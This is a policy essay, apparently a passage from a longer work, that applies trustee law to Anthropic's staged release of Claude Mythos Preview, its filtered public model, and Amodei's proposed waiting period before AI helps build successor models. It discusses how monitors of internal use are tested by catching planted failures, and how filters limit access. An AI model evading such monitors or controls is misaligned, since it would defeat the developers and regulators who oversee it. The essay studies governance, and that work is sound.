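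For AI, conversion means replacing a hazardous use with a safer one that keeps much of the benefit. A delay that changes nothing else is not conversion, because it only postpones the same danger.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had decided not to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

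One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to that machine. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

Defenders and attackers need the same skill to find such flaws. Anthropic therefore first gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, then widened access in stages.

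| Date in 2026 | Who gained access to this class of model | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations | Security work only, with up to $100 million of free use |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, many in power, water and health care | Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements |
| 9 June | The public, through a model called Claude Fable 5 | Filters sent risky questions to a weaker model |
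| 6 October | Security professionals who qualified for one of three levels of access | Fewer filters for approved work |

Once the free use ran out, partners were to pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

The public waited nine weeks after the April announcement for a model of this class. During that time, they mainly missed out on help with programming, research and office work. Meanwhile, some of the world's richest companies had the model, and many water and power companies had to wait until June. The choice was defensible, though it looks unfair, because a flaw in widely used software endangers everyone who runs it. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the organisations it added in June could affect more than 100 million people.

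Fable 5 comes closest to conversion. Its filters screen for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8, a less powerful model, would answer most of the blocked questions. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, the filters activate in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, so most users lose very little.

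It is less clear how much safer the filters made the model. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5 and said the model's safeguards were robust enough. Both statements could be true, because a filter that blocks nearly a whole subject is easier to build than one that separates good uses from bad. But a trustee who changed a valuation that quickly would owe the beneficiaries an explanation.

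The restricted stage also gave defenders time to repair software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from Anthropic, states that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. To that extent, Anthropic had converted the asset by turning a dangerous ability into safer software that people will still be using after attackers have similar models.

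Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went much more slowly. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Around September, the security company VulnCheck counted 26,153 findings, of which maintainers had fixed 202, or less than 1 per cent.

That percentage makes the project look worse than it was. The total includes minor and unconfirmed flaws, and it probably leaves out what partners fixed in their own software. Only 2,736 of the findings had reached Anthropic's disclosure ledger, and maintainers had fixed about 7 per cent of those. Still, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) had counted 97 fixes in early June, so maintainers were completing only about 35 a month. At that pace they would need more than five years to fix the nearly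 2,300 flaws outstanding in the ledger, while Anthropic expected rivals to catch up within a year. Maintainers may speed up, and Anthropic says some fixes go unrecorded, but the gap is very large.

For much open-source software, therefore, the delay mostly postponed the risk. Too few people were available to check and repair the flaws, yet Anthropic offered $100 million in free use of the model and only $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. More money for repairs would probably have made the same delay more useful.

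In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denied that the model was better than others at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic had released too few details. If he is right, withholding the model kept little from attackers. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks.

Schneier's argument is stronger for ordinary repairs. Companies used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already public, to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own software in three weeks. A steward should therefore find out how much of the benefit a less dangerous model can provide before using a more dangerous one.

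Project Glasswing also covered only access from outside the company. It set no limit on using the model to help build its successors, although Anthropic considered catastrophic harm more likely to come from internal use than from customers.

### A wait before models build their successors

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a law that would cover internal use. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the frontier as a whole. The company had already asked in June for mandatory testing and government authority to block dangerous deployments.

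Suppose a company wants to build a model much more capable than its last one. Under the plan, it would have to assess the risks when training began and again when its staff started using the model. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the model for dangers such as help with biological weapons. Evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would check that the company's safeguards worked as described. In *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh (2026) compared these evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside banks.

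Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the terms of a proposal and supports most of them. Under the proposal, the government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. If the government allowed the model, the company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable, but could use it for other work immediately. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

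The same model can have both harmless and dangerous uses, but a rule that bars one use for a time lets a laboratory's customers keep the others. Drawing the line will be hard, though, because AI already helps with many routine tasks in building AI, such as writing code to filter data. Amodei places these tasks at one end of a spectrum, with models building their successors without any human understanding at the other. An evaluator would need to see what staff ask the model to do.

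Executors had a year to sell a hazardous asset, and keeping it became harder to justify as that year passed. The wait in Amodei's plan works almost the opposite way, because the company may begin the hazardous use after 60 or 90 days unless the agency steps in. The waiting rule does not require the company to do anything else during that time.

The agency's power to lengthen the wait is closer to a trustee's power to postpone a sale, which trustees had to exercise deliberately. For AI, the safer rule would require a deliberate decision to end the wait, so that the hazardous use could not begin just because an agency failed to act.

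Amodei's last principle partly fills this gap. Under it, the government would block models that reached certain levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Parekh thinks this principle and the blocking power together come close to a licence to train. A wait without such a condition is only postponement, but a wait with one could be a form of conversion, because the company would have to make the model safer before going further.

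The US government has already stopped access to a model after its release. Anthropic noted that the government issued an export control directive suspending all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a more restricted version. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that a later version, Fable 5.1, was generally available, while Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners. Amodei's plan would let the government act before training, under a defined procedure.

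### What Anthropic did itself

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, and may lengthen it over time. It also put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that the company had also paused general releases of new frontier models.

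The company used some of the time for upkeep. It moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is hard to interpret unless we know how serious the issues were, but this kind of work can turn a delay into conversion.

Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimated how much delay each measure would cause. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applying to every model improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first by roughly two weeks and the second by roughly four. The six-week delay in training would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue.

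These are middle estimates from a model with a very wide range of results, and Lifland thinks the last one is slightly too low. But they suggest that the length of a delay is a poor predictor of what it achieves. If oversight research is a year behind the AI models it has to oversee, an extra two months would close a sixth of the gap.

### Rivals who do not wait

Amodei said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A single company that waited 90 days could therefore lose its lead to a rival that did not wait and might be less careful. The same obstacle prevents a laboratory from removing the danger by selling a model.

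The objection is a good reason for a law that binds every American company, and it helps to explain why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself. It is a weaker argument against the law. By Lifland's estimates, the wait would use up about two months of the lead over China before AI research became fully automatic. That is a real loss, but most of the lead would remain. Amodei also wants tighter export controls on chips, which would slow Chinese companies.

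The objection is much stronger against a wait of several years. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without falling behind.

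Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. His disagreement with Lifland depends largely on how long it will take to learn to build superhuman AI safely. If a year or two is enough, one country can probably accept the delay, but if it takes ten years, no domestic waiting period will be long enough.

A steward should not accept without evidence the objection that a rival would deploy a model anyway if the company waited. Any trustee could say that somebody else would have held the shipping shares, and a court would disregard it. The argument can matter for AI because a rival's model may harm the same people, but only if waiting would increase the total danger. A company that relies on it should show which rival would catch up, how soon, and why its own speed is not making that rival hurry.

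### "Regulatory capture"

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council on science and technology, has attacked the proposals. In September he asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). The question is fair because a trustee's duty does not depend on other trustees doing theirs. Anthropic's voluntary steps answer part of it, though 14 days is much less than Amodei thinks the law should require.

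Sacks then called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while companies making many small custom models cannot. If an assessment cost $2 million, it would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion, but half the revenue of one earning $4 million.

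Small companies bear the cost only if the law covers them. Amodei refers to frontier models and frontier companies, so a business that adapts a small model for its own invoices should be exempt. But VandeHei and Allen point out that small models can also be dangerous, especially if people can download them and remove the safeguards. Legislators would have to base the threshold on what a model can do, and keep adjusting it as small models improve.

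Other critics doubt Anthropic's motives. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* noted that an earlier call for a pause came days after Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and that sceptics saw such warnings as business strategy. Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16 per cent on the day of the November essay. A one-day rise can have many causes, but investors evidently did not think the company had made a ruinous sacrifice.

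Parts of the plan are hard to explain as regulatory capture. Companies usually want one national law that overrides stricter state laws, and protection from lawsuits if they comply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei rejecting both. Under the plan, states could pass stricter laws than the federal one in most areas, and a company that obeyed the federal law would still be liable for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care.

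Amodei still has a conflict of interest even if he is sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Amodei wanted to influence the pace of a race his own company was winning, and argued that he should not have so much power over it. Trust lawyers would agree that when a trustee profits from keeping an asset, somebody else should decide whether to keep it, even if the trustee's advice is honest and correct.

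### Critics who want more

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's own safety standard is "woefully inadequate", so other companies would not be safe even if they all matched it. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a rival plan on the same day as Amodei's. They wanted shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards before each new step. Parekh noted that they named no government role or means of enforcement, which makes their plan weaker than Amodei's in practice.

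Lifland's main technical objection is to the kind of limit Amodei now prefers, which would block models that become too capable for their safeguards. Parekh explains that this limit rewards companies for making models safer. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies may spend on making AI more capable, an option Amodei considered in September.

Trustees have had the same choice between a fixed rule and a standard of judgement. A limit on computing power resembles the old list of approved investments, which was crude but easy to check, while Amodei's thresholds resemble the modern duty to invest prudently, which is better in principle but needs someone competent to apply it. Courts had centuries of experience with investments before they relied on that duty. Nobody has comparable experience judging whether a frontier model is safe, and Lifland thinks the science of risk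 assessment is too immature to avoid contested decisions. For the next few years, a crude limit may protect future people better, perhaps alongside thresholds that can replace it once testers have shown their judgements are reliable.

### People who cannot wait

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Many people alive now are in the same position, and if AI is going to cure major diseases, Bostrom's model implies that even a two-month delay will lead to deaths. Those patients are beneficiaries too, and the Virginia court that made a trustee sell an unproductive farm would not have let a trustee ignore them.

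The best reply is that a steward can slow one use of AI without slowing the rest. During Amodei's wait, a hospital could still use the new model to read scans, and a chemist could still use it to look for drugs. The wait would set them back only by delaying later models. A general pause would set them back more, so anyone who proposes one has to show that it would also remove more of the danger.

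Filters can harm patients as well. A biologist working on a vaccine may ask the same questions as somebody planning an attack, and so get answers from a weaker model. A steward could remedy this by checking who is asking and removing filters for people with a good reason, much as Anthropic offers security professionals three levels of access. These checks take staff and time, and they will favour large institutions unless somebody pays to check small ones.

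### A procedure for a steward

Suppose a company has finished a model that can keep a customer's accounts, find flaws in software and speed up the training of its successor. The company should first classify each of these deployments separately, asking who benefits now, what later people could lose, and whether they could ever recover it. Using the model to build its successor needs the most scrutiny. The company should base each classification on evidence about the deployment's effects and revise it when that evidence changes.

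The company should then write down what it knows about each deployment and when it learned it. The record should include test results, monitoring failures and the views of staff who disagree. As in the Dennis case, a missing record can count against a steward, and a dated one protects an honest steward from being judged on facts that emerged later. An outside evaluator should hold a complete copy, because companies tend to redact what they publish.

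Next, the company should replace hazardous uses with safer ones that keep most of the benefit. It could let the model prepare payments but have a person approve them. It could give software maintainers early access to the model's ability to find flaws, along with money for repairs, and offer the public a filtered version. It could bar the model from working on its successor but let researchers use it to improve monitoring. If an older model can do nearly as well, the company should use that one.

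Every restriction needs a review date and a condition for lifting it. The company might review the restriction after 90 days and allow work on the successor only if its monitors catch at least 95 of 100 failures that testers planted. If they catch 80, the restriction continues and the company sets a new review date. If the date passes without a decision, the restriction also continues, but whoever is responsible must explain the lapse and how it harms the people who are waiting. Otherwise caution could become a habit, as it did with Quincy's bonds.

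Finally, a steward who profits from keeping a hazardous use, whether a laboratory or a government that owns shares in one, should ask somebody else to decide. The steward also has to ask the right question, as the Providence bank learned when it relied on a court's answer to a different one. A company should ask whether the use should continue at all, given the interests of present and later people, not just whether its next release meets its own policy.

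No public body in the United States yet has this job. VandeHei and Allen noted that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws, only a voluntary accord that companies had signed at the White House. Until one does, a company could bind itself not to end a wait without the consent of an independent panel whose members own none of its shares. Anthropic's 14-day wait does not meet this standard, because Anthropic alone decides whether to extend it.
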